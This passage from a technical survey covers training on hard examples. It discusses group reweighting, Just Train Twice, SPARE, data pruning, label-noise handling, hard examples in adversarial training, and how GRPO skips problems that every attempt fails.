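Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the program keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, using that group's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the model on the weighted loss. In the toy data set, with the usual $\eta$ of 0.01, the minority's weight would be about five times the majority's after 100 steps if their losses stayed at 1.70 and 0.08 respectively. As the minority's loss falls, the gap between the weights stops growing.

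Liu and colleagues compared these methods with Learning from Failure, which trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss that favours easy examples, so it learns the shortcut, and the second gives each example a weight equal to the first network's share of their combined loss on it. The Group DRO figures come from the original Waterbirds paper:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
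|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CVaR | No | 96.0% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 91.2% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Across these data sets and two text data sets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO, which uses group labels, but it lost more average accuracy on CelebA. On one of the text data sets, where the task is to detect toxic online comments, just balancing the two labels did about as well as Group DRO, so shortcuts may not have been the main difficulty.

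The "No" in the second column is also too favourable, because all five methods used group labels in a validation set to choose their settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on the worst Waterbirds group and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, below ordinary training with well-chosen settings. The validation set can be small, since about 119 labelled pictures kept worst-group accuracy at 86.9% on Waterbirds, but someone still has to know what the shortcut is before labelling them.

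### Finding the groups earlier

An error set is a rough guide to the groups, because a model can get a minority example right by luck or a majority example wrong for an unrelated reason. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, use the model's raw outputs from the first one or two passes instead. They prove that, early in the training of a two-layer network, the contributions of the core and spurious features to the output grow in proportion to

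$$\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $\lVert v_c\rVert$ and $\lVert v_s\rVert$ are the sizes of the two features, $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ count the examples with the spurious feature in class $c$ and in the other class $c'$. For the toy data set, the two quantities are 0.125 and 1.8. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the two groups are therefore already far apart, with the model's output for a cow at 1.925 on grass and -1.675 on sand.

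SPARE clusters the model's outputs within each class, then samples examples from small clusters more often, roughly in inverse proportion to cluster size. In the SPARE paper's comparison, its worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, against 83.1% and 81.5% for Just Train Twice and 89.9% and 88.9% for Group DRO. SPARE used about as much compute as one ordinary training run, while Just Train Twice used five to six times as much because it trains on extra copies of examples.

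SPARE's advantage was larger on UrbanCars, a data set with two shortcuts. City cars usually appear against an urban background and beside an object such as a fireplug, while country cars usually appear against a rural background and beside an animal. When Just Train Twice collected its errors after one pass, its accuracy dropped by 8.1 points on unusual backgrounds and 13.3 on unusual objects. When it collected them after two passes, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points. Reducing reliance on one shortcut had increased reliance on the other, probably because a small error set needs very heavy weights, which also apply to any weaker pattern within it. SPARE's accuracy dropped by 5.3 points on unusual backgrounds and 3.1 on unusual objects. When both were unusual, it dropped by 8.9 points, compared with at least 40.1 for Just Train Twice.

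Yang and colleagues also applied SPARE to a nine-class version of ImageNet with no known shortcuts. The clusters showed that the network was using green leaves to recognize insects. SPARE raised minority-group accuracy from 80.8% to 92.3% on frogs and from 91.7% to 92.9% on insects. Just Train Twice made the same gain on frogs but lowered accuracy on insects to 75.0%. The comparison favours SPARE somewhat, since the researchers labelled the test groups according to a shortcut that SPARE had found.

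### When the weights stop mattering

The main objection to all these methods concerns networks that can fit their whole training set. When an example's margin $m$ is large, its log-loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Giving the example a weight of $w$ changes that to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\ln w$. For a weight of 100, that is 4.6. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters, which multiplies every margin. A shift of 4.6 matters when the margins are around 5 and hardly matters when they are around 500.

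For a linear model, this process ends at the maximum-margin solution, which depends only on the positions and labels of the examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore note that training with or without weights leads to the same classifier. A perturbation changes the examples' positions, so it also changes the solution. For instance, a worst-case attack lowers each margin by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, which grows with the parameters, so its effect on the solution does not fade.

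The toy data set can show the difference once the model has a way to memorize. Take 950 majority and 50 minority examples, and give each one a noise feature of size 10 that no other example has. The maximum-margin solution is the smallest set of parameters that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and it can be worked out exactly:

| Change to the training data | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin on new minority examples |
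|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.29 | -0.23 |
| Minority examples count 19 times | 0.69 | 0.29 | -0.23 |
| 900 majority examples removed | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Copies added with the spurious sign flipped | 1.43 | 0 | 0.71 |

Without changes, the model uses the shortcut and memorizes the 50 exceptions, so it fails on new exceptions. Reweighting makes no difference. Removing majority examples works because it takes away most of the examples that made the shortcut useful. Adding flipped copies, which keep the original noise, works even better, but only because the perturbation targets exactly the spurious feature.

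Sagawa and colleagues explain the first row by arguing that models tend to fit the data with as little memorization as possible. A model that relies on a strong shortcut has to memorize only the exceptions, while one that relies on a weak or noisy core feature has to memorize something about a large share of the examples. They prove that in an extreme case, with fewer than one minority example in 2,000, a large enough linear model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a model with no noise features, trained on weighted examples, gets less than a quarter wrong. In their simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only if the majority was large and the spurious feature was much clearer than the core one.

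Real networks showed the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues trained a 10-layer network on CelebA, weighting examples by group, and varied the network's width. The narrowest version, which could not fit all its training data, misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. Versions wide enough to fit everything misclassified more than 60% of the worst group, although their average error was lower. When they instead balanced the groups by discarding data, a wide network trained on 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

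### Stopping early, limiting the parameters and retraining one layer

The objection concerns unlimited training, but early stopping ends training while the margins are still small enough for the weights to matter. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that the benefit of weighting by group or class wore off during training on several data sets, and that stopping when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest preserved it. Group DRO with early stopping reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst-performing Waterbirds group, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training.

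Strong regularization works by keeping the parameters, and so the margins, from growing. Sagawa and colleagues found that it also lowers average accuracy in large networks. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the best penalty on squared weights for Waterbirds was 10,000 times as strong for Just Train Twice and Group DRO as for ordinary training. Part of the effect that a comparison attributes to sampling therefore depends on the penalty used with it.

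Retraining only the last layer gets around the objection in another way. A network's last layer is a linear classifier that combines the features computed by the layers below. The procedure, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Take held-out examples with equal numbers from every group, and record the features the network computes for them.
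3. Discard the old last layer and fit a new linear classifier to those features. To reduce the effect of chance, repeat this on 10 random balanced subsets and average the results.

The new classifier sees balanced data, so it does not need weights, and the network has had no chance to memorize the held-out pictures.

Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of each network on balanced data to test whether the group methods had learned better features or had only combined them better. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the ordinary network's accuracy on the worst group from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the Group DRO network went from 90.6% to 90.0%. After retraining, no group method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any of the six data sets, which included satellite pictures, chest X-rays and text.

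On these benchmarks, reweighting mostly changed how the network used its features, a narrower effect than changing which features it learns. This may be partly because the networks were pretrained and already had features for birds and faces. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining greatly affected feature quality, while strong regularization usually added little. With a newer pretrained network, ordinary training followed by last-layer retraining reached 97% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 92% in CelebA.

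The procedure still needs group labels for the held-out set, and its results can depend on where that set comes from. When Yang and colleagues retrained the last layer on balanced training data rather than new data, worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds but 80.1% on CelebA and 44.5% on UrbanCars.

### Upsampling without a known shortcut

Later work has tried sampling hard examples more often in datasets with no known shortcut or defined groups. In *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Their method, USEFUL, trains a network for a few passes and splits each class into two clusters by the network's outputs. It then adds one copy of every example in the cluster with the higher average loss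 and restarts training from scratch.

The idea came from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that computes each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, in a small convolutional network, this method learns fast and slow features at more even speeds than gradient descent. Adding copies of examples that lack the fast features is meant to have a similar effect by changing only the training data.

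USEFUL reduced test error on five sets of photographs. It copied about 30% of the examples on CIFAR-10 and up to 60% on the others, so training took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long, not counting the first few passes through the data. Copying random examples helped much less, so longer training does not fully explain the gain. The copied CIFAR-10 pictures tended to show small or partly hidden objects. On Waterbirds, USEFUL improved accuracy by 5.8 points on a test set with balanced groups. Methods aimed at the worst group produce much larger gains, although the measures differ.

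*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on commercial language models, whose customers can choose the training examples but cannot change the loss. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 examples raised its accuracy on the same kind of data from 85.0% to 92.5%, but lowered its accuracy on six harder test sets from other sources from 64.8% to 59.6%.

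The researchers then replaced up to 1,500 of the 10,000 examples with harder ones, keeping the balance of labels the same. They judged difficulty in several ways and also checked 50 of the chosen examples for wrong labels by hand:

| Examples added | Accuracy on harder test sets | Wrong labels among those checked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 4% |
| Random | 59.5% | |
| Misclassified by the fine-tuned model | 59.4% | 54% |
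| Rated most difficult by the model before fine-tuning | 60.5% | 16% |
| Most uncertain for the fine-tuned model | 61.1% | 24% |

Choosing misclassified examples, as Just Train Twice does, brought no benefit, probably because of mislabelled examples. Choosing uncertain examples raised accuracy by an average of 1.45 points across six test sets, which was statistically significant with 20 training runs but not with five. Most of that gain came from one test set on causes and effects, where accuracy rose by 7.5 points, while the average gain on the other five was only about 0.25 points. Even the best selection left the model less accurate on the harder sets than it had been before any fine-tuning.

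### Sampling and perturbing together

If weights fade and perturbations last, it makes sense to combine them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*, do this with a method called W2D. For each batch, W2D keeps the examples with the highest loss, between 10% and 50% of the batch. It then sets to zero the internal features that contribute most to the network's prediction on those examples, and updates the network on what remains. With $e$ for the layers that compute the features, $d$ for the layers that turn them into an answer, and $m$ for a mask of zeros and ones, the objective is

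$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{m,\,w_i}\; w_i\,\ell\big(d(m\odot e(x_i)),\,y_i\big), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Some examples might never be hard enough to be chosen, so W2D uses whole batches for the last 20% to 40% of training.

An earlier comparison of many methods motivated W2D. In that comparison, the method that handled changes of style best, such as from photographs to sketches, masked predictive features, while the one that handled shifts in a spurious correlation best emphasized hard examples. Across seven data sets, W2D was the only method tested that consistently beat ordinary training on both kinds of shift, and it ranked in the top three on each. However, for two of the data sets with a spurious correlation, the researchers followed the benchmark's practice of choosing settings with data from the test distribution, which would not be available in real use.

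Like random masking, W2D can also do harm, because the feature it hides may be the core one.

### Removing easy examples, or adding more of them

Discarding easy examples avoids the problem of fading weights, because removed examples no longer affect the maximum-margin solution. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, automated this with an algorithm called AFLite. It trains many linear classifiers on random parts of the data, using features from a pretrained network, and tests each classifier on the examples it was not trained on. AFLite then removes the examples that the classifiers most often get right, and repeats the process until the data set is small enough or few easy examples remain.

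On a standard language-inference data set, filtering reduced a strong model's test accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well on the remaining examples. Models trained on filtered data did better on some data from other sources. AFLite needs no group labels, but it does not separate examples by why they are easy, so it removes those with a clear core feature along with those that have a shortcut. It can also remove too many examples. If it removed every majority example from the toy data set, the spurious feature would perfectly predict the opposite label, and a model could learn the reversed shortcut.

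Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue that filtering can make models look more robust than they are, because it may never remove every shortcut and the subtle ones that survive are hard to notice. They propose that researchers instead fill the training set with examples in which the shortcut works and test on examples in which it fails. These splits were much harder for models than the original ones, and harder even than test sets that people had written to be difficult.

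The two proposals serve different purposes. Training only on majority examples would not lead a model to prefer the core feature, so amplifying a bias is useful as a severe test of a learning method but is a poor way to train a model for use. However, Reif and Schwartz's criticism weakens one kind of evidence for AFLite. Low accuracy on a filtered data set shows that many easy examples are gone, but a model trained on the rest may still rely on a shortcut that the linear classifiers missed.

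## When does training on hard examples do harm?

Training on hard examples does harm when a model can lower its loss on them only by memorizing them, learning wrong labels or relying on a shortcut. It can also waste computation, because a problem far beyond a model's ability may give it nothing to learn from. A high loss does not distinguish these examples from useful hard examples, which reveal where a shortcut fails.

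### Four reasons an example can be hard

An example can have a high loss for at least four reasons:

- **It is rare.** A cow on sand has a perfectly clear shape, but the training data contain few of them and the model relies on grass.
- **It is mislabelled.** Someone has marked a picture of a cow as "camel".
- **It is ambiguous.** The picture is so dark or blurred that even the best possible model could only guess.
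- **It is beyond the model's present reach.** The label is right and the input is clear, but the model lacks a skill it needs, as when a model that can manage three steps of arithmetic gets a problem with fifteen.

Extra weight on a rare example pushes the model towards the core feature, but on a mislabelled example it pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and on an ambiguous one towards more confidence than the evidence supports. When an example is too hard for the model, the effect depends on the training method. In supervised training, the model can memorize the answer without learning the skill, while in reinforcement learning it is given only a reward, which it may never earn.

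The toy data set shows how poorly loss separates these cases. We can add a picture of a cow on grass labelled "camel" and a picture so dark that both features are zero. The model with $a=b=1$, which relies on the shortcut, has a loss of 2.58 on the mislabelled cow, 1.70 on a cow on sand and 0.69 on the dark picture, so hard example mining would choose the label error first.

### Following an example through training

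One way to get more information is to track each example over the whole of training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) did this for text data sets in *Dataset Cartography*. After each of $E$ passes through the data, they recorded the probability $p_e$ that the model gave to an example's label, then computed the mean and the spread:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\mu)^2}$$

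$\mu$ is called the confidence and $\sigma$ the variability. Plotting one against the other gives a map with three regions. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, and hard-to-learn examples have low values of both. Examples with high variability are called "ambiguous" because the model's answer kept changing, though a person might find them perfectly clear.

Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard-to-learn examples were often mislabeled, while ambiguous examples contributed most to accuracy on data from other sources. Training could also fail without enough easy examples.

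Such a map can still fail to distinguish a rare example from a label error. In the toy data set, the probability of the right label for a cow on sand drops from 0.5 to about 0.1 within a few steps of gradient descent, and takes about 90 steps to rise back above 0.5. The probability of the label "camel" for the mislabelled cow falls to about 0.03 over the same period. A map drawn after 20 steps would put both examples in the hard-to-learn region. Only longer training would separate them, but by then a model with enough noise features could have memorized the label error too.

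### Subtracting the loss that training cannot remove

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) proposed a different test in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*. They first trained a second, often smaller model on held-out data. An example's reducible loss is the current model's loss on it minus this reference model's loss:

$$\text{reducible loss} = \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x), y\big) - \ell\big(f_{\text{ref}}(x), y\big)$$

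At each step the method draws a large batch, keeps the examples with the highest reducible loss and trains on those. A mislabelled example should have a high loss under both models, so its reducible loss, which is the difference between the two, is small or negative. An example the current model already gets right also has little loss to reduce. On Clothing-1M, a set of clothing photographs from the web with many wrong labels, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than training on random batches and ended with 2% higher accuracy.

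On the toy data set, the result depends heavily on the reference model. The table compares one that uses only the core feature ($a=10$, $b=0$) with one that has learned the same shortcut as the current model, more confidently ($a=b=2$):

| Example | Current loss | Reducible loss, core-only reference | Reducible loss, shortcut reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Cow on sand | 1.70 | 1.69 | -1.35 |
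| Cow on grass, labelled "camel" | 2.58 | -2.43 | -2.43 |
| Picture too dark to read | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

With the core-only reference, the method correctly ranks the cow on sand far above every other example. With the other reference, it discards the cow on sand along with the label error. Held-out data from the same source as the training data usually contain the same shortcut, so a reference model trained on them will probably learn it too. Reducible-loss selection is therefore a good defence against noisy labels but a risky way to find the examples that matter for worst-group accuracy.

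### Taking outliers out of the error set

Just Train Twice upweights the examples its first model misclassified, including any mislabeled examples where the model's prediction didn't match the incorrect label. These can be common. In the earlier experiment on commercial language models, 54% of the misclassified examples checked by hand had wrong labels.

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, tried to remove such examples from the error set before upweighting it. They used two text data sets. The task in FEVER is to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. MultiNLI has the similar task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In both, words such as "not" and "never" usually go with one label, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

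To find outliers, they took the features $h$ in the model's second-to-last layer and measured their distance $D$ from the average for the example's class:

$$D^2 = (h - m_c)^\top S_c^{-1}\,(h - m_c)$$

Here $m_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $S_c$ describes how features vary within the class. A difference therefore counts for more in a direction where the class varies little. The test flagged about 2,000 misclassified examples in each data set.

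On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.3%, and average accuracy stayed at 83.0%. On FEVER, worst-group accuracy did not improve (50.5% before, 50.2% after), but average accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.4%. Chen and colleagues read 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each data set. On FEVER, they found 24 label errors among the outliers and one among the other examples. On MultiNLI, they found 10 among the outliers and four among the others. One claim gave a song's release date as 1968 and was labelled "supports", although the evidence gave the date as 1998.

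Removing label errors may explain part of the gain, but most of the outliers examined had correct labels. Hardly any outliers came from the MultiNLI group that improved, so removing them must have helped that group indirectly, perhaps by changing the boundary between classes.

### A hundred pictures with a line through them

Mislabelled and ambiguous examples are obvious candidates for removal, but a hard example can do harm even if its label is right. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that correctly labelled pictures can teach a network a shortcut when their core feature is hard to learn.

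They first trained a 20-layer network on ordinary CIFAR-10 and measured its error on each picture early in training. They then drew a line through the middle of 100 pictures of one class (2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained a new network. To test the new network, they drew the same line on pictures of a second class and counted how many it assigned to the first.

Almost no test pictures fooled the networks when the line was on the 100 easiest pictures, but nearly all did when it was on the 100 hardest. With the line on the easiest pictures, the networks used it during the early passes through the data but later stopped relying on it.

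The gradient calculation suggests why. If the animal is easy to recognize, the probability the network gives to the wrong answer soon approaches zero, and training on the picture stops increasing the network's reliance on the line. The error remains if the animal is hard to recognize, and the network can reduce it most quickly by relying on the line.

Removing the hardest pictures should therefore weaken the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim tested this on CelebA by training a network to classify gender on data in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The network misclassified many women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the pictures of men with glasses greatly improved its accuracy on these women, while removing up to 97% of the easiest pictures of men with glasses did not help. Removing the hardest pictures from each class also worked, and it did not require knowing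 who wore glasses.

This second version works only when the shortcut is weak. Pictures with glasses were spread about evenly between easy and hard, so removing the hardest pictures removed the harmful ones too. In Waterbirds, the background is a strong shortcut, so nearly every picture that fits it is easy, and the hardest pictures are mostly birds on the wrong background. These are the examples that Just Train Twice upweights, and removing them would make the shortcut more reliable.

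For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels and removed the hardest examples only from the groups where the shortcut works. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.8% to 90.9%. Just Train Twice, which had no group labels in training, reached 86.7%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy reached 75.9%, below the 77.7% that the paper lists for Group DRO.

The same data set can contain some hard examples worth upweighting and others worth pruning. Suppose a model uses the background as a shortcut for classifying birds. A bird on a misleading background is hard because the shortcut fails, and training on it helps. Training on a bird that is difficult to make out against its usual background encourages the model to rely on the shortcut, because the background still predicts the right label. Ranking all examples by loss mixes these two kinds.

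### Hard examples in adversarial training

Adversarial training makes every example harder, so it can turn a difficult picture into one the network can fit only by memorizing it. Two papers in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* connect this to robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy on new pictures late in training.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by their average loss throughout training. They then trained 18-layer networks on the 10,000 easiest pictures, the 10,000 hardest or a random 10,000, with equal numbers from each class. With multi-step attacks during training ($\varepsilon = 8$), the network trained on the easiest pictures did not overfit, the one trained on random pictures did, and the one trained on the hardest did little better than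 guessing on attacked test pictures. Training longer or changing the optimizer did not fix this. A network trained on the hardest pictures without attacks still reached useful accuracy.

When Liu and colleagues trained on the full data set, the loss fell first on the easiest tenth of the examples. Late in training, it began to fall quickly on the hardest tenth, while robust error on new images rose.

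They also derived this effect for a linear model. Each class is a cloud of points around a centre at distance $r$ from the boundary between classes, so a larger $r$ means easier data. The full data set mixes several such clouds, with a share $p_k$ at distance $r_k$. If the model trains only on examples at distance $r_l$, its error on attacked test data is

$$R(r_l, \varepsilon) = \sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l) - \varepsilon\big)$$

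where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, and $g$ increases with $r_l$. Easier training data therefore give a lower error. When the centres are close to the boundary, noise makes up more of what separates the training examples, and the model learns a direction that suits this noise. The gap between training on easy and hard data also widens as $\varepsilon$ grows. The proof assumes more dimensions than examples and data that a linear model can separate even under attack.

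*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler reason why combining attacks with hard examples does harm. Suppose an example lies at distance $d$ on the correct side of a linear boundary, and an attack can move it $\varepsilon$ closer to the boundary. The probability of the wrong answer rises from $1/(1+e^{d})$ to $1/(1+e^{d-\varepsilon})$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it rises from 0.018 to 0.029 for an easy example at $d=4$, but from 0.27 to 0.38 for a hard one at $d=1$, an increase nearly ten times as large. The attack therefore adds more to the hard example's gradient than to the easy one's.

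In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the learning rate dropped after 100 passes through the data. From then on, robust accuracy on the hardest training pictures rose and robust accuracy on the test set fell, while accuracy on the easiest training pictures barely moved. They then removed 10,000 of the 50,000 training pictures:

| Training pictures removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
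| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest pictures raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the network learns non-robust features from the hard pictures. These features help on clean test data, where no attacker reverses them.

Neither paper recommends simply discarding hard examples. Liu and colleagues found that adding harder pictures to the training set still improved the best robust accuracy, as long as training stopped early. Lee and colleagues keep hard examples but soften their labels. A hard picture of a cow might have a target of 80% cow, with the rest shared among the other classes, while an easy one keeps a target close to 100%. The network can then learn from the hard picture without being trained to predict "cow" with near-total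 confidence.

### When attacking the hard classes works better

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, found that hard examples helped in the same kind of training. They trained on all of CIFAR-10 but attacked only some of the pictures. When they attacked only cats during training, the network correctly classified 37.8% of attacked test pictures from the other nine classes. When they attacked only cars, which are easier to classify, the figure was 17.1%. A network trained without attacks scores close to zero.

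The difficulty of the attacked class mattered more than its similarity to the class being tested. Training with attacks on cats, one of the hardest CIFAR-10 classes, gave 53% robust accuracy on trucks. Training with attacks on cars, which are more like trucks but among the easiest classes, gave only 35%. Attacking the hardest classes first also worked better than choosing classes at random, until eight of the ten classes were attacked.

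This does not contradict the overfitting results. Losch and colleagues kept the easy pictures in training but did not attack them, whereas Liu and colleagues removed them. Losch's group also stopped training when robust accuracy peaked, before the network could memorize the hardest pictures. And a hard class is different from a set of hard pictures, since even in a hard class like cats, most photographs show a recognizable cat.

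The measure of difficulty differs too. Losch's group used entropy, which is high when a classifier spreads its probability over several classes:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c} p_c(x)\,\log p_c(x)$$

Entropy is computed without the label. A clear photograph of a cow labeled "camel" has low entropy but high loss. Ranking by loss therefore puts label errors at the top, while ranking by entropy tends to leave them out but still selects ambiguous pictures.

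The advantage of hard examples shrank on more complex data sets. But attacking only half of the training data recovered most of the usual robustness, even on a 200-class version of ImageNet, so the clearest practical benefit may be reduced computation.

### Why an impossible problem teaches nothing

Language models now often train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the reward $r_k$ of attempt $k$ becomes an advantage:

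$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \delta}$$

The mean and standard deviation are computed over all attempts at the same problem, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's advantage is about -0.38.

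If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the gradient. The same happens if all eight succeed. When the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $G$ attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mix, 8 attempts | Chance of a mix, 64 attempts |
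|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47.4% |

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts and makes eight attempts per problem, only about 8% of problems yield any success. The model still has to generate all the attempts, so most of the computation on such problems is wasted. This does less harm than learning a wrong label, because GRPO in effect skips a problem when every attempt fails. Supervised fine-tuning would still train the model to reproduce the given answer.

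### Fine-tuning on the pictures a model always gets wrong

In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this skipping explains why reinforcement learning often performs better than supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar data. They asked Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both pictures and text, to name the objects in ImageNet photographs from 100 classes. After a brief warm-up, the model gave eight answers for each training picture. A picture counted as easy if all eight were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise.

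They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of pictures of each kind. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of ImageNet objects, such as drawings and sculptures, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that fool classifiers. These are the results for the version with 7 billion parameters:

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.26% | 57.32% | 41.13% |
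| Easy | 79.22% | 59.37% | 42.16% |
| Medium | 85.52% | 58.67% | 42.49% |
| Hard | 85.34% | 43.25% | 34.93% |

Training on hard images raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 7.08 percentage points but lowered it on ImageNet-R by 14.07 points. Training on medium-difficulty images gave the same gain on ImageNet without the loss on ImageNet-R, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet would not see the difference.

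A small share of hard pictures was enough to do harm. They made up 13.5% of the full training set, but training on a mix with only 5% lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by 3.74 points compared with a mix that had none. Hard pictures also produced larger gradients throughout training, so they had a disproportionate influence on the model.

After training on the full set, the model scored 49.58% on ImageNet-R with supervised fine-tuning and 51.38% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Supervised fine-tuning without the hard pictures reached 55.90%, which supports the idea that much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from skipping them. All three scores were below the model's 57.32% before this training.

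The result was weaker on a second task, in which the model had to draw a box around the object that a phrase described. Training the larger model on hard examples changed its accuracy on the two unfamiliar test sets by less than a point. On one of those sets, GRPO beat every version of supervised fine-tuning at both model sizes.

Lu and colleagues do not separate the reasons their hard pictures were hard. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the ImageNet label exactly, so the hard set may include mislabeled pictures, pictures of several objects, and pictures that the model recognized but named differently. Learning the names ImageNet uses would raise accuracy on ImageNet, and could partly explain why the gain did not carry over.

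### Why simple problems help with long ones

GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures to learn, but the mix does not guarantee learning. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task in which a mix is easy to get and a model can still learn nothing.

The input lists the links of two separate chains of $n$ points each, in jumbled order, and gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write down other points first, but training rewards only the final answer. The efficient method is to follow the links forward one at a time. At the start of training, the model is slightly more likely to move forward, but it sometimes moves back or jumps to the other chain.

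When the model starts near the end of its chain, moving forward often leads straight to the right answer, so the reward favours forward steps. When it starts far away, it almost certainly jumps between chains before it finishes and, by symmetry, is then equally likely to end on either one. It therefore succeeds about half the time, almost regardless of how it moved.

Ran-Milo's group proved both halves of this for a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, in simplified form:

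- If a fixed share $c$ of training problems starts within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in a time proportional to $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$. This then holds for problems of any length up to $n$, including lengths absent from training.
- If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

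The first result also requires the remaining training problems to be long, with none of medium length, but experiments suggest this condition is unnecessary.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. The difficulty of a problem depended on how much reasoning it took to find the requested variable. All the test problems had difficulty 15:

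| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on exactly the kind of problem in the test gave the worst result. A second model, which had already seen worked solutions to easier problems, showed the same pattern at difficulty 20. Simple problems still helped when the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems stayed the same, so the greater variety of the mixed data does not fully explain the gain.

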